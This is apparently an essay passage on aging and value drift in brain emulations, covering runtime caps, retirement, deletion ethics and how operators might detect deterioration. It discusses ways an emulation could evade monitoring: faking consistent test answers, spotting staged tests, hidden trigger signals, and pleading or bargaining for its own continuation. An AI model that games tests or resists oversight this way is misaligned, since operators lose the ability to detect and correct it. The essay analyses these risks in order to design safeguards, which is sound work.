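The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagrees in *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?* (2015). He points to Linux, which began as an operating system for one type of processor and now runs much of the internet. More than 14,000 programmers have contributed to its core, which has over 20 million lines of code, and Lemire considers it far more flexible than the original. He credits modularity, because if a phone loses its sound, programmers can look for the fault in a few thousand lines of code and ignore the rest. Brains are partly modular too, since a stroke can take away someone's sight without affecting their ability to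 walk.

Hanson replied that Linux has lasted because its architecture suits a stable problem. When a problem changes enough, he said, programmers usually have to start again. In a podcast interview, *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (Filiatrault, 2025), he still argued that large programs inevitably deteriorate.

This reply is hard to test, because Hanson can say that a program's architecture suited the problem if the program stays flexible with age, and that it didn't if the program becomes rigid. Lemire asks for a way to measure the age of software, which would help, but neither of them provides one. If Hanson is right, the danger depends on the job. A guard whose duties never change might last much longer than a researcher who has to master a new field every few decades.

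A commenter on Lemire's post wonders how much of the original Linux code survives. If a system stays flexible by replacing all its parts, an emulation might avoid rigidity in the same way and end up with different values.

Firms and empires are weaker evidence, because they can decline when rivals improve or good leaders leave. Hanson also says he knows of no data on whether cities, nations or languages age. He accepts one clear exception to his rule. Species that can live in many environments seem to keep their ability to adapt for millions of years, but they do this while their members age and die. A project that retired old emulations and started fresh ones would do the same.

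### Aging and experience

Older people are usually worse than younger ones at solving unfamiliar problems, though they often know more. Some of the reasons are biological. Lemire mentions lost neurons, inflammation and falling hormone levels, and says about a third of people who reach 90 have dementia. Modelers could leave these biological changes out of an emulation, although a scan of an old brain would copy the damage already there. But they could not remove the effects of experience without preventing the emulation from learning.

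How much of the decline comes from experience is disputed. One commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Can you think of exceptions?* points out that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, though their tasks never change. Biological aging alone might therefore explain the brain's decline. Another cites the observation that scientists rarely abandon an outdated theory, so it disappears only when they die. But a scientist who has spent 40 years on a theory also has less to gain from a new one. An emulation would face the same incentive, and its operators could counter it by paying for time to retrain.

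Human studies can't easily separate the effects of long experience from those of an aging brain, because anyone with 80 years of experience also has an 80-year-old brain. Artificial neural networks offer a rough test, since they have no cells to age. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as a much simpler network's.

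So experience alone can make a learning system rigid. Dohare's team also found that they could prevent this rigidity by continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units. Human brains are very different from these networks and learn a wide variety of things for decades. Still, the experiment makes Hanson's worry more plausible and suggests that rigidity might be treatable. Treating an emulation this way would mean editing its brain, which risks illness and value drift.

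### How much personality changes over a lifetime

Psychologists study long-term change by testing the same people years apart and correlating the scores. A high correlation means people mostly kept their places relative to one another.

*The rank-order consistency of personality traits from childhood to old age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies. *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six* (Damian, Spengler and colleagues, 2019) followed Americans for 50 years. *Personality Stability From Age 14 to Age 77 Years* (Harris, Brett and colleagues, 2016) followed Scots for 63 years and summarized several earlier studies.

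| Years between tests | People | Correlation | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 | Adults aged 50 to 70, many studies | 0.74 | Roberts and DelVecchio |
| 30 | 99 men, from middle age to about 77 | 0.28 to 0.74 | Harris and colleagues |
| About 40 | 799 Hawaiians, from elementary school | 0.00 to 0.29 | Harris and colleagues |
| About 45 | Harvard alumni, from about 22 to 67 | 0.19 to 0.38 | Harris and colleagues |
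| 50 | 1,795 Americans, from about 16 | 0.23 on average | Damian and colleagues |
| 63 | 174 Scots, from about 14 | −0.14 to 0.12 | Harris and colleagues |

The low correlations come from studies that began in childhood or youth, when people change fastest. Roberts and DelVecchio found a correlation of only 0.31 over about seven years in childhood. In their analysis, stability kept rising until about age 50, but *Personality Stability and Change*, a later analysis of data from 178,503 people, found little increase after 25. An emulation of a mature adult would probably change more slowly than the teenagers in the longest studies. Replication Index's *The Hierarchy of Consistency Revisited* (2019) reports correlations of 0.72 to 0.85 over 20 years.

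### Measurement error and real change

The two results seem to conflict. Damian's team found modest stability in personality over 50 years, while Harris's team found no significant correlation over 63 years for any of six characteristics. Most of the difference may come from how the two teams measured personality.

Scores vary with mood, carelessness and the choice of questions, so even someone who hasn't changed will score differently on two occasions. The reliability of a test is the correlation that researchers would get if nobody changed. If both tests are equally reliable, then:

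real stability = observed correlation ÷ reliability

Damian and colleagues raised their average from 0.23 to 0.31 when they corrected for error, which amounts to a reliability of about 0.74.

The Scottish study had a bigger problem, which was that different people rated the participants at each age. Teachers rated them at 14, with a single question for each characteristic. At 77, the participants rated themselves, and so did someone who knew them well. The two sets of ratings at 77 correlated at only 0.26 to 0.48. If teachers and participants agreed no better than that, a real stability of 0.31 would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.08 to 0.15. With 174 people, chance can easily shift a correlation by 0.15, so the study could not reliably distinguish modest stability from none. When Harris's team allowed for differences between raters, the estimates for stable moods and conscientiousness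 rose to 0.26 and 0.22, with wide margins of error.

Correlations also miss any change that everyone shares. In Damian's sample, average scores moved by about half a standard deviation over 50 years, mostly toward greater maturity. A change that size would take an average person past about 69% of their peers' original scores. Shared change matters most to a project that runs many copies of one template, because the copies could all drift together without changing rank. The usual direction is encouraging, since most people become more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable. Hanson expects older emulations to lie less and commit fewer crimes.

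### How much values change

A guard can remain conscientious but come to care about the wrong people, so studies of values are more relevant to value drift than studies of personality, though they cover shorter periods. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used surveys of 1,209 German peace activists over 18 years and 19,566 members of the general population over 26 years. All the values it measured changed up to age 40. People came to care more about helping others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power.

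In Dutch data, people's values change more slowly later in life. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 people for 12 years and found change mainly in the youngest generation. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu) used a sample of 10,860 people over 11 years and found that values kept changing into late adulthood.

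Smallenbroek and Stanciu also cite studies in which repeated tests of values correlated at 0.75 after six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years. Few people change their values in six weeks, so the first figure is a fair estimate of the tests' reliability. Dividing 0.56 by 0.75 to correct for measurement error gives a stability of about 0.75. That is low for such a short period, but the longer studies followed people through major changes such as migration or parenthood. Becoming an emulation would be at least as big a change. However, *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, which compared answers two years apart, found that the values people considered most important were also the most stable.

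Political opinions can last for decades. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Contrary to folk wisdom, political beliefs stable over time* describes surveys that began in 1965 and still had 935 participants in 1997, whose beliefs stayed broadly the same. But according to Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*, older Americans' attitudes on race and civil liberties sometimes changed more than younger people's, perhaps because they had more room to change.

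### What happens after a century

Researchers disagree about whether personality stability keeps falling over time or eventually levels off. Replication Index gives estimates of 0.98 and just over 0.99 for stability from one year to the next. If stability shrinks by the same proportion every year, the correlation after 200 years would be 0.02 at a yearly rate of 0.98, and 0.13 at 0.99. An emulation's personality would then be hardly more similar to that of its younger self than to a stranger's.

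But *Stability and Change of Personality Traits, Self-Esteem, and Well-Being* (Anusic and Schimmack, 2016) attributes 83% of the reliable differences between people's personalities to influences that don't change. If that remained true indefinitely, the correlation between people's personalities at the start and 200 years later would still be about 0.83.

Fraley and Roberts (2005) explain why stability might level off. Random events change people, but their genes stay the same, and they tend to choose surroundings that suit them. An emulation might lack both steadying influences, because its operators may choose its surroundings and its cells have no genes unless modelers simulate what genes do. We therefore can't tell from human data which forecast is better for emulations, even if psychologists settle the question for people.

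### How to set the cap

A cap based on the observed human range might stop emulations at a total mental age of 90. An emulation of someone scanned at 45 could then run for 45 subjective years. This rule is simple and easy to defend, but an emulation that worked 12 hours a day in one small virtual world might become rigid sooner than a 90-year-old with a varied life.

A cap based on measured drift would let each emulation run until it had changed too much. This treats individuals more fairly, but it needs precise tests. If a test has a reliability of 0.75, operators who compare one score from the start with one from later can be 95% confident that an emulation has changed only if the scores differ by more than about 1.4 standard deviations. That is nearly three times the average change that Damian's team found over 50 years. Averaging eight independent tests on each occasion would reduce the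 threshold to about half a standard deviation. An emulation that wanted to keep running could also try to hide the drift by repeating its old answers.

Operators could instead base the cap on the task. A guard who learns the job in a few months could serve for two years and then hand over, while a chemist might need 15 years to finish a research program. This avoids running emulations longer than the work requires. But the length of a project doesn't show how long a mind can stay healthy, so a task that needs 300 years would not justify a cap that long.

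These rules work best together. The task would set the normal term, the human range would set the maximum, and the term would end early if a test showed serious drift.

A project could raise the maximum running time as it learned more. Hanson notes that emulations could see roughly how their lives will go by watching older copies in the same jobs. Volunteers doing harmless work could run ahead of everyone else, and at 1,000 times human speed they would live through a century in about five weeks. As in the trials for choosing a template, several hundred would have to stay well to show that the risk was low. If some became ill, nobody would have experience treating minds that old.

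### One long life or many short ones

A cap on running time is a bigger drawback when each new emulation has a lot to catch up on. Copies of a trained emulation need no general training, but each successor must still learn what its predecessors discovered.

The table shows a series of emulations holding one post, one after another, over the 4,000 subjective years in Salamon and Shulman's example. Each emulation spends its first five years learning the earlier work.

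| Runtime cap | Emulations needed | Years spent learning | Years of new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 400 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 years | 200 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 40 years | 100 | 500 | 3,500 |
| 100 years | 40 | 200 | 3,800 |
| None | 1 | 5 | 3,995 |

Raising the cap from ten years to 40 adds 1,500 years of new work, while raising it from 40 to 100 adds only 300. A cap of about 40 years therefore seems to lose little work, unless the field becomes much harder to learn. If catching up took 20 years, a 40-year cap would leave only half of each run for new work. Successors could study while their predecessors were still working, which would save time but require running two emulations at once.

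A cap on each emulation's age would barely limit work that can be divided into short jobs. In his 2012 talk, Hanson imagined a plumber who splits into 1,000 copies each day. Each copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The survivor remembers a leisurely life, working two hours a day, although the copies together do 2,000 hours of work daily.

Other work has to happen in sequence. If a safety design needs 100 rounds of improvement, each taking a year and depending on the result of the last, the rounds will take 100 subjective years even with a million copies. Extra copies could check the results or try alternatives, but they couldn't start round two before round one was finished. Under a 40-year cap, three emulations could complete the sequence in turn if each spent its first five years catching up.

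Many projects mix the two. Hanson describes a software developer who designs the main parts of a program, splits into copies that each build one part, and ends up as a single copy that tests the whole. That copy remembers building only one part. Hanson also suggests that a very fast individual might spend a whole subjective lifetime on one software system. A cap would rule out such a project only if one mind had to learn more than it could within the cap. Human science has made great progress even though scientists' careers last only about 40 years.

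### The last-period problem

A fixed cap gives every emulation a known last day. People often cooperate partly because they expect to deal with each other again, and this reason weakens as the end approaches. Economists call this the last-period problem.

Selten and Stoecker (1986) had students play a series of ten-round games in which each player gained by cheating, but both did better if neither cheated than if both did. Experienced players usually cooperated until shortly before the end and then cheated. As they played more games, they tended to plan to cheat earlier.

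An entirely selfish guard faces a similar choice. If each month in its post is worth b to it, it has n months left, and it would lose the post for taking a bribe worth g, it gains by taking the bribe when:

g > n × b

An emulated guard that values a bribe as much as 12 months in its post is tempted only in its last year, when it has less than that to lose. But if its operators foresee this and stop trusting it for that year, it has less to lose, and the temptation starts earlier. The most tempting bribe might be more life, because a thief with spare hardware could offer to run the guard past its time limit.

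A guard that cares about the public has other reasons to refuse. Copies made for short tasks always depend on such reasons, since they are always near the end of their run. But a project that worries about value drift should not rely on good values alone, particularly in its oldest emulations.

Operators could make the last day unpredictable. If a guard had a 1 in 120 chance of finishing each month, it would always expect about ten more years of work and would never reach a known final year. But about 2% of guards would still be working after 40 years, so the project would also need a fixed maximum, and the few guards who neared it would know that their last day was approaching.

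Slow retirement would give the guard something to lose even on its last day. If retirement is worth R to the guard and operators would withhold it after a betrayal, the bribe has to satisfy:

g > n × b + R

The slow speed makes this threat stronger. At one-thousandth of human speed, a retiree lives less than nine hours per calendar year. If operators discovered a betrayal after ten calendar years, the guard would have had less than four days of retirement, and the operators could still withhold almost all of the retirement it was promised.

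The promise works only if emulations believe it. A company that had shut down its retired emulations to save money would have trouble convincing the next guard.

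## What becomes of an emulation at the end of its working life

When an emulation reaches its runtime cap, its operators can delete it, store it without running it, run it very slowly, or let it live at human speed. The table compares these outcomes for an emulation that worked at 1,000 times human speed, with slow retirement defined as running at one-thousandth of human speed.

| Outcome | Cost per calendar year, compared with the working emulation | What the emulation keeps | Danger to others |
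|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | None | Nothing, though other copies may survive | It may resist beforehand, and someone may have a hidden copy |
| Storage | Storage space only | Its whole mind, if somebody wakes it | A thief could run it |
| Slow retirement | A millionth, plus memory | Less than nine hours of life per calendar year | A thief could speed it up |
| Life at human speed | A thousandth, plus memory | An ordinary life among humans | It can act and share secrets as fast as a human can |

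Running retired emulations at human speed can cost little if the workers run much faster. If a project staffs one post for four calendar years at 1,000 times human speed, under a 40-year cap, 100 emulations will retire from it. Running all 100 at human speed would cost a tenth as much per calendar year as running one worker. Slow retirement would reduce that to a ten-thousandth. But if the workers ran at only five times human speed, each retiree at human speed would cost a fifth as much as a worker.

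### Why slow retirement costs so little each year

Slowing down a retired emulation doesn't reduce the computation that each subjective year requires, although Hanson calls slow retirement "very cheap". A computer does the same work whether it runs that year in about nine hours, at 1,000 times human speed, or over 1,000 calendar years, at one-thousandth of human speed. The retiree saves money only by postponing the expense. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, describes retirees who live on investment income.

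A fund that earns 2% a year after inflation can pay a fixed yearly cost indefinitely if it starts with 50 times that cost. To run indefinitely at human speed, a retired emulation would need enough money to pay for 50 subjective years. At one-thousandth of human speed, it would need only enough for 18 subjective days, which most workers could presumably save.

But the retiree would depend on its hardware, its fund and the law for as long as it ran. If there is a constant chance each calendar year that a war, a bankruptcy or a new law will end the retirement, then:

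expected subjective lifetime = speed factor ÷ yearly risk

The table assumes a yearly risk of 1%.

| Speed factor | Subjective time the fund could buy at once | Expected subjective lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 years | 100 years |
| 0.1 | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.01 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 0.001 | 18 days | 5 weeks |

Slowing down a retired emulation reduces its running cost and its expected subjective lifetime in the same proportion, so the cost per subjective year stays the same. At one-thousandth of human speed and a yearly risk of 1%, the retiree has about a one in 23,000 chance of completing a single subjective year. Even at a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance would be 37%. Slowing down is worthwhile if computing becomes much cheaper or the world becomes safer, because the retiree could then speed up again. If the world becomes more dangerous, the retiree would have done better to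 live its subjective years early.

Few human institutions have lasted long enough to keep such a promise. Kongō Gumi, a Japanese temple builder founded in 578, was the world's oldest company when debts forced it to sell its business in 2006. A slow retiree would have experienced those 14 centuries as 17 months. In medieval England, wealthy people left money for chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for their souls forever. Parliament abolished the chantries in 1547 and gave their property to the Crown.

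A society of emulations might be less stable still. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, point out that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property were as frequent as they have been historically, but on a digital timescale, anyone living a normal human lifespan would have to survive an implausible number of them. Hanson suggests that the whole era of emulations might last only a year or two. A slow retiree would experience two years as less than 18 hours.

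### Why memory limits the saving

Because a slow emulation needs as much memory as a fast one, its cost per calendar year is:

memory cost + speed factor × cost of computing at human speed

While computing is the main expense, halving an emulation's speed almost halves the total cost of running it. Once memory is the main expense, slowing down further saves very little. AI Impacts placed the slowest economical speed where the two costs are about equal. Its 2015 estimates of that speed ranged from a hundred-trillionth to a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth, at which one subjective second takes 317 calendar years.

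At one-thousandth of human speed, memory would add almost nothing to the cost on any of these estimates. However, the estimates depend heavily on the price of computing. AI Impacts' *Cost of human-level information storage* assumed that a brain holds 10 to 100 terabytes, which cost at most seven cents an hour to store on the disks of the time. Its preferred estimate of the computing cost was $4,700 to $170,000 an hour, but it mentioned estimates as low as $3. At $3 an hour, the economical limit could be as high as a fortieth of human speed, and slowing the retiree further, to a thousandth, would save little more money.

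The memory estimate also looks low. It assumes about one byte per connection, but even at that rate, AI Impacts' (2015) own count of the brain's connections implies 180 to 320 terabytes. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) describes a simulator that uses seven bytes per connection, or 700 terabytes for 100 trillion connections. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, ran a model of that size on a supercomputer and saved memory by regenerating connections when they were needed. That works when the connections follow a general rule, but an emulation's connections hold one person's memories, so the computer would have to store them individually.

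### Why a slow emulation is safer but not cured

*The Ghosts Of Em*, a blog post by Hanson, compares slow retirees to ghosts. The retirees have little wealth or status, respond slowly and make poor allies, so other emulations can usually ignore them. They are also easy to watch. If a retiree runs at one-thousandth of human speed, a human inspector has nearly 17 minutes to think about each subjective second of its behavior, and a plot that took the retiree a subjective month to prepare would take 83 calendar years.

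Slowing an emulation down doesn't treat its deterioration, though. A guard whose values have drifted would keep those values, and if a thief moved it to hardware that ran at 1,000 times human speed, it could prepare its month-long plot in 44 minutes. It would also probably remember how the locks work, since it would have had little subjective time to forget.

A retiree could also gain influence through its savings. At 2% a year, money left untouched for 1,000 years would grow about 400-million-fold. No real fund is likely to grow that much, but even a small fraction of that growth would let a retiree hire much faster agents. The project could reduce this risk by requiring the fund to pay out whatever the retiree does not need for its running costs.

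Slowing down an ill emulation may be worse than useless. A month of severe depression still feels like a month, even if it lasts 83 years by the calendar. Researchers might discover a treatment in that time, but they could also discover it while the emulation was in storage and feeling nothing.

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, considers what would follow if emulations of humans became mentally ill. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, he argues that if we may not end a biological patient's life, we may not end the life of the equivalent emulation either. Researchers could then have many emulated patients to support. Like healthy retirees, these patients would cost little to run compared with very fast workers but much more compared with slow ones.

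### Storing a mind for later

Storage would also suit an emulation that is healthy but too dangerous to run. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that AI systems may deserve compensation for restrictions that protect public safety. They add that society could store the systems and compensate them later, once it had better defenses. A guard with altered loyalties could similarly go into storage now and have a good life when it no longer threatened anyone.

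They recommend saving the full state of today's most advanced AI systems whenever an operator shuts one down, and suggest spending perhaps 0.1% of the running budget on this. For an emulation with a 40-year career, 0.1% of the computing budget would pay for 2,800 years of storage, assuming that storing a mind costs 1/70,000 as much as running it at human speed. That is the highest ratio AI Impacts derived from its preferred costs.

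For a short-task copy that ran for an hour, the same percentage would pay for only about three days of storage. A project could instead save the copy's starting state and all the input it received afterward, which is one of Bostrom and Shulman's cheaper options. To recover the copy, operators would have to rerun that hour, which would repeat any suffering in it.

Storing an emulation is better than deleting it only if somebody eventually wakes it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad ask what "end game" would keep backups from ultimately being destroyed. They also object that making backups to avoid wrongful destruction can lead to more wrongful creation.

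Experience with frozen bodies is discouraging. In the 1970s, the Cryonics Society of California let the bodies in its vault at Chatsworth thaw after the money to keep them cold ran out. Stored data can also outlast the machines that read it. The BBC published its Domesday Project, a survey of British life, on videodiscs in 1986, and by 2002 few working machines could play them. An emulation retired to a slower speed, unlike one in storage, at least has a chance to notice that something is wrong and object.

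### Whether operators may delete a healthy emulation

Deletion is easiest to defend for a copy that has existed for an hour, because the copy loses little more than a person does by forgetting an evening. An emulation that has worked for 40 years has decades of memories and friendships that exist nowhere else. Theories of identity differ on whether its template survives in the remaining copies, but deleting the emulation destroys a great deal under any of them.

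Bradley and Saad argue that destroying a person is normally a serious wrong, and that a company can't easily excuse it as self-defense. They compare killing an emulation because it might become dangerous to assassinating innocent scientists because someone might misuse their abilities. The company also created the danger. If the emulation could otherwise have lived indefinitely, deletion might deprive it of more than death deprives a human.

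A project also cannot make up for deleting some copies by treating others well because, as Bradley and Saad point out, a generous gift to one person does not repair a wrong to another. If a project deleted 99 copies of a chemist, giving the hundredth a long and comfortable retirement would not make up for the deletions.

The usual justification for deleting an emulation is that the template agreed to it before the scan. This is a stronger justification than any Emma's makers could offer. Bradley and Saad object that Emma could not have consented to the process that shaped her consent, but a template is an adult whose mind nobody engineered. If the template understood the terms and would have refused the scan without them, the project seems to have wronged no one by offering them.

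As with restoring a healthy emulation, the objection is that the agreement is out of date. Bradley and Saad note that when a mind changes greatly, its consent at one time doesn't guarantee its consent at another. They would also require stronger evidence of consent when a procedure mainly benefits other people, as doctors do when someone offers a kidney to a stranger.

Choosing whom to scan raises another difficulty, because a project that interviews 1,000 people and scans the one most willing to be deleted gets much the same result as one that engineers consent. Bostrom and Shulman think an AI system capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it. But they call such consent "not reliably sufficient" to protect the system, partly because copying could turn one unusually compliant individual into an enormous exploited underclass.

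Human law gives advance consent some weight in decisions about death. In 2016, a Dutch doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced dementia, who had earlier requested euthanasia in writing. In 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court confirmed that doctors may follow such a request when dementia has left the patient unable to express a wish. This rule is unusually permissive, but it would not cover a healthy emulation that says it has changed its mind.

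Advance consent is therefore a good reason to make an emulation stop working but a poor reason to delete it. Airline pilots accept that they must stop flying passengers at 65, and they lose a job they may love, but they keep the rest of their lives. An emulation that no longer wants to live is a different case, because its consent is current. Hanson expects that emulations will usually have a right to suicide. Operators would still need to check that the emulation wasn't ill and had a decent alternative to dying.

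Compulsory slow retirement is worse than losing a job but not as bad as dying. If a retiree ran at one-thousandth of human speed, human friends with 40 years left to live would all be dead after what felt to the retiree like about two weeks. It might find company among other slow retirees, but it would lose everyone else it knew. Forcing this on a healthy emulation to save a thousandth of a worker's running cost seems hard to justify. The case would be stronger for an emulation that had become dangerous, though storage might be kinder.

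Operators also need to avoid rewarding protest. If they spared only the emulations that pleaded to live, the others would learn to plead. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026), which discusses research on AI systems that might have interests of their own, warns against giving them incentives to display distress or argue for their preservation, and recommends keeping deletion to a minimum. Offering every emulation the same retirement would satisfy both recommendations.

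### Who could guarantee a retirement

The company that employed the emulation is the least reliable guarantor of its retirement, because it would save money by breaking its promise and might go bankrupt anyway. It could instead pay the whole cost of retirement into an independent trust before the emulation started work. The law would have to allow emulations to be beneficiaries of trusts. English law also limits most private trusts to 125 years, which a retired emulation running at a thousandth of human speed would experience as about six and a half weeks.

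An insurer or a government could take over if the trust failed. In the United States, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal agency, pays many company pensions up to a legal limit when the employer can't. It has existed since 1974, which an emulation running at one-thousandth of human speed would experience as about 19 days. But a government could also take the trust's money, as happened with the chantries.

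In an online discussion, *video robin hanson uploads economics 101*, one commenter asks how a retired emulation could collect its investments if the society of emulations decided not to honor them. Another replies that today's workers could rob pensioners but don't, because people who aren't retired are not a real political group. This is partly reassuring, since working emulations would expect to retire too. But human pensioners also vote in large numbers. Hanson thinks emulations might weight votes by speed, which would give a retiree running at a thousandth of human speed a millionth of the vote of a worker running at 1,000 times human speed. Even with a full vote, the retiree would have 44 subjective minutes to follow a month-long election campaign.

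Retirees run at human speed pose the opposite problem. If a million copies of one guard worked at 1,000 times human speed under a 40-year cap, about 25 million would retire every calendar year, all with similar opinions. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

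The other copies of the same person might guarantee an emulation's retirement better than a government would. Hanson expects such copies to form clans whose members share finances and trust each other more than families do. Working copies would have a selfish reason to protect retired ones, because they would soon need the same protection. However, if employers discovered a dangerous weakness in the template, every working copy could lose its job at once, and the clan would have no income to support its retirees.

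Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce an agreement permanently. Two parties who distrusted each other could build one together, or the less expert party could design it and the other could inspect it. A treaty bot might protect retired emulations for thousands of years. But Bostrom and Shulman warn that the same technology could enforce tyrannical rule, so a government should be very sure of a law before making it that hard to change.

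Keeping copies with several hosts would reduce the risk without requiring anything so permanent. Suppose three hosts in different countries each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing their copy of a retiree. One runs the retiree, the other two keep yearly backups, and the remaining hosts replace any lost copy before the next year. The chance of losing all three copies is one in a million in a given year and about 0.1% over 1,000 years. Restoring a yearly backup would erase less than nine subjective hours. But a world war could destroy all three copies at once, and a thief would have more places to steal one from.

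The most believable promise is probably 40 years of life at human speed, paid for in advance. The guarantor would have to last only as long as pension funds already do, and former colleagues could check that it kept the promise. A retiree that wanted to see the distant future could still choose to slow down, provided it understood the risk and could speed up again.

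## Detecting deterioration and combining the safeguards

Operators can restore a sick emulation, slow down a lonely one or retire a drifted one early only if they notice that it has changed. To detect changes, they can give it psychological tests, inspect the running model, stage situations to see how it behaves, or ask an earlier version of it to judge how it has changed.

### Repeated psychological tests

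Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose using standard psychological tests to check how closely an emulation matches the original person. Operators could repeat the tests later to look for deterioration. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, for example, people work out a sorting rule from feedback, and the rule then changes without warning. An emulation that took longer each year to give up the old rule might be growing rigid.

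An emulation's test results should be compared with its own earlier results. If the template was dyslexic, the emulation should be too. Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload, because becoming an emulation may itself change someone's personality and goals.

False alarms are a serious problem when deterioration is rare. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined screening staff at US security agencies with lie detectors. It considered a hypothetical test that catches 80% of spies and is more accurate than polygraphs are likely to be in practice. If ten of 10,000 employees were spies, the test would catch eight of them and wrongly flag about 1,600 innocent people. Suppose a test this accurate were given to 10,000 emulated guards, ten of whom had deteriorated. If operators restored every guard that failed from an earlier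 backup, they would correct eight guards and erase the recent memories of about 1,600 healthy ones.

Frequent testing adds to the problem. If each monthly test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a healthy emulation has a 99% chance of at least one during a 40-year career. A failed test should therefore lead to more tests before anyone restores the emulation. Operators could run these on a copy of its current state, so the working emulation loses no time and can't learn the questions.

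Tests also miss cases. Linssen and Koene point out that a well-designed test can detect faking by checking whether answers are consistent, but an emulation that remembers what it used to believe can give consistent answers that are no longer true.

### Inspecting the running model

Operators can record the activity of every simulated neuron, which no doctor can do with a living patient. Linssen and Koene list simple measures, such as how often neurons fire and how closely groups of them fire together. A sudden increase in synchrony might indicate a seizure, but the software can also cause one by calculating in time steps that are too long. Learning changes a brain's activity too, so operators would see many changes unrelated to illness. Researchers can't yet interpret neural activity in general.

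*AGI and Lock-in* suggests holding thousands of conversations with copies of a person and using the recorded brain activity to train software that might recognize emotions, topics and lies. The paper would treat an attempt to work out whether a situation is a test as a warning sign. A supervisor could also watch only the brain activity that reveals a change of goals, because hearing the argument that caused the change might alter the supervisor's goals too.

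A guard whose loyalties have shifted over 50 years may sincerely believe that it is doing its duty, so a lie detector would miss the change. It is also likely to flag a loyal guard by mistake, since a loyal guard has to imagine betrayals to prevent them.

Relying on one detector could make it less useful over time. If operators restore every emulation it flags and keep the rest, they will gradually collect emulations whose disloyalty it can't recognize. They could reserve a second detector only for checking how well the first is working.

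### Staged situations

Operators could test a guard by offering it a fake bribe or sending it a forged order and watching what it does. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that testers at least as capable as their subject can spot any flaw that would give a test away. Copies of the guard would be well suited to checking the tests, since they would know what would make them suspicious.

Some situations take too long to stage. To test whether a guard would betray its post for a friend of five years, operators would have to simulate five subjective years of friendship. Other situations depend on information that the testers don't have. Suppose an accomplice multiplies two very large prime numbers, gives the guard the result, and tells it to act only when someone sends it the two primes. Even testers who knew about the plan couldn't work out the primes, so they couldn't fake the signal. *AGI and Lock-in*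 recommends closer supervision whenever a mind receives something its testers could not have produced.

A healthy guard can also fail a clumsy test. If it realizes it is being tested, it may open the store because it knows the store is empty.

### Whether suspicion makes emulations reliable

Hanson expects emulations to behave especially reliably in unusual situations because they will suspect a test. This makes sense for bribes. If a guard would lose ten times as much by getting caught as it would gain from a bribe, it should refuse whenever it thinks there is more than a 1 in 11 chance that the offer is fake. If operators run nine test copies for every working guard, each copy has good reason to think it is probably being tested.

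However, Hanson (2001) argued in an earlier essay, *How To Live In A Simulation*, that people who might be living in a simulation should, other things being equal, care less about others and live more for today, because the simulation might end soon and the distant people in it might not exist. He also thought they should try to seem praiseworthy to whoever was watching. A guard that reasoned this way would refuse bribes but might not care much about the public, and a promised retirement would mean less to it.

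The two arguments apply to different situations. Suspicion probably helps when the guard knows what its operators want to see. It is less likely to help in an unforeseen emergency, because a guard that has been through 50 fake break-ins may treat a real one as another drill. Good behavior that depends on suspicion would also end if the guard became certain that nobody was watching.

Staged situations also make paranoia harder to diagnose. An isolated chemist's insistence that someone is forging its messages is normally a sign of illness, but if its operators do forge messages, the chemist may be correct.

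Even honest tests can harm morale. The National Research Council warns that routine screening may make innocent employees anxious and less productive, because a false result could put their loyalty in doubt. Operators could limit the damage by promising never to fake messages from an emulation's family and friends, and by letting an outside inspector check that they kept the promise. The emulation could then trust those messages, but anyone who wanted to corrupt it would know that it trusted them.

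### Asking an earlier self

Operators can check an emulation for deterioration by starting an old backup and comparing the two versions. To test for rigidity, both could study the same unfamiliar programming language. If the earlier version learned it much faster, the later one would probably have lost some ability to adapt. To test for breakdown, the earlier version could talk to the later one and notice oddities that a stranger would miss.

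Judging values is harder because the two versions know different things. *AGI and Lock-in* describes three signs of drift:

- The later self wants something that plainly contradicts values it once stated clearly.
- An earlier self hears a short but accurate account of the later self's wishes and is sure that they break a rule it never wanted broken.
- The later self's conclusions depend on something that should not matter, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

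Operators could look for the second sign by having other minds search for accurate summaries that would make the earlier self object. But someone who searches hard enough can make almost any change sound bad. For example, "It no longer visits its mother" is accurate but misleading if the mother has died. The later self should therefore be able to reply. It should not write the whole account, though, because it knows exactly which arguments its earlier self finds persuasive.

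An earlier self may also object to a change for the better. A commenter on *Alignment as uploading with more steps* points out that a child of four or five would want an adult to spend far more on candy and toys. An objection is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong.

Operators should use the oldest suitable backup to judge later versions. If each year's version judged only the next, small changes could add up unnoticed. But even the oldest backup shares the template's blind spots, and it can't detect a fault that was there from the start.

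### Where the safeguards conflict

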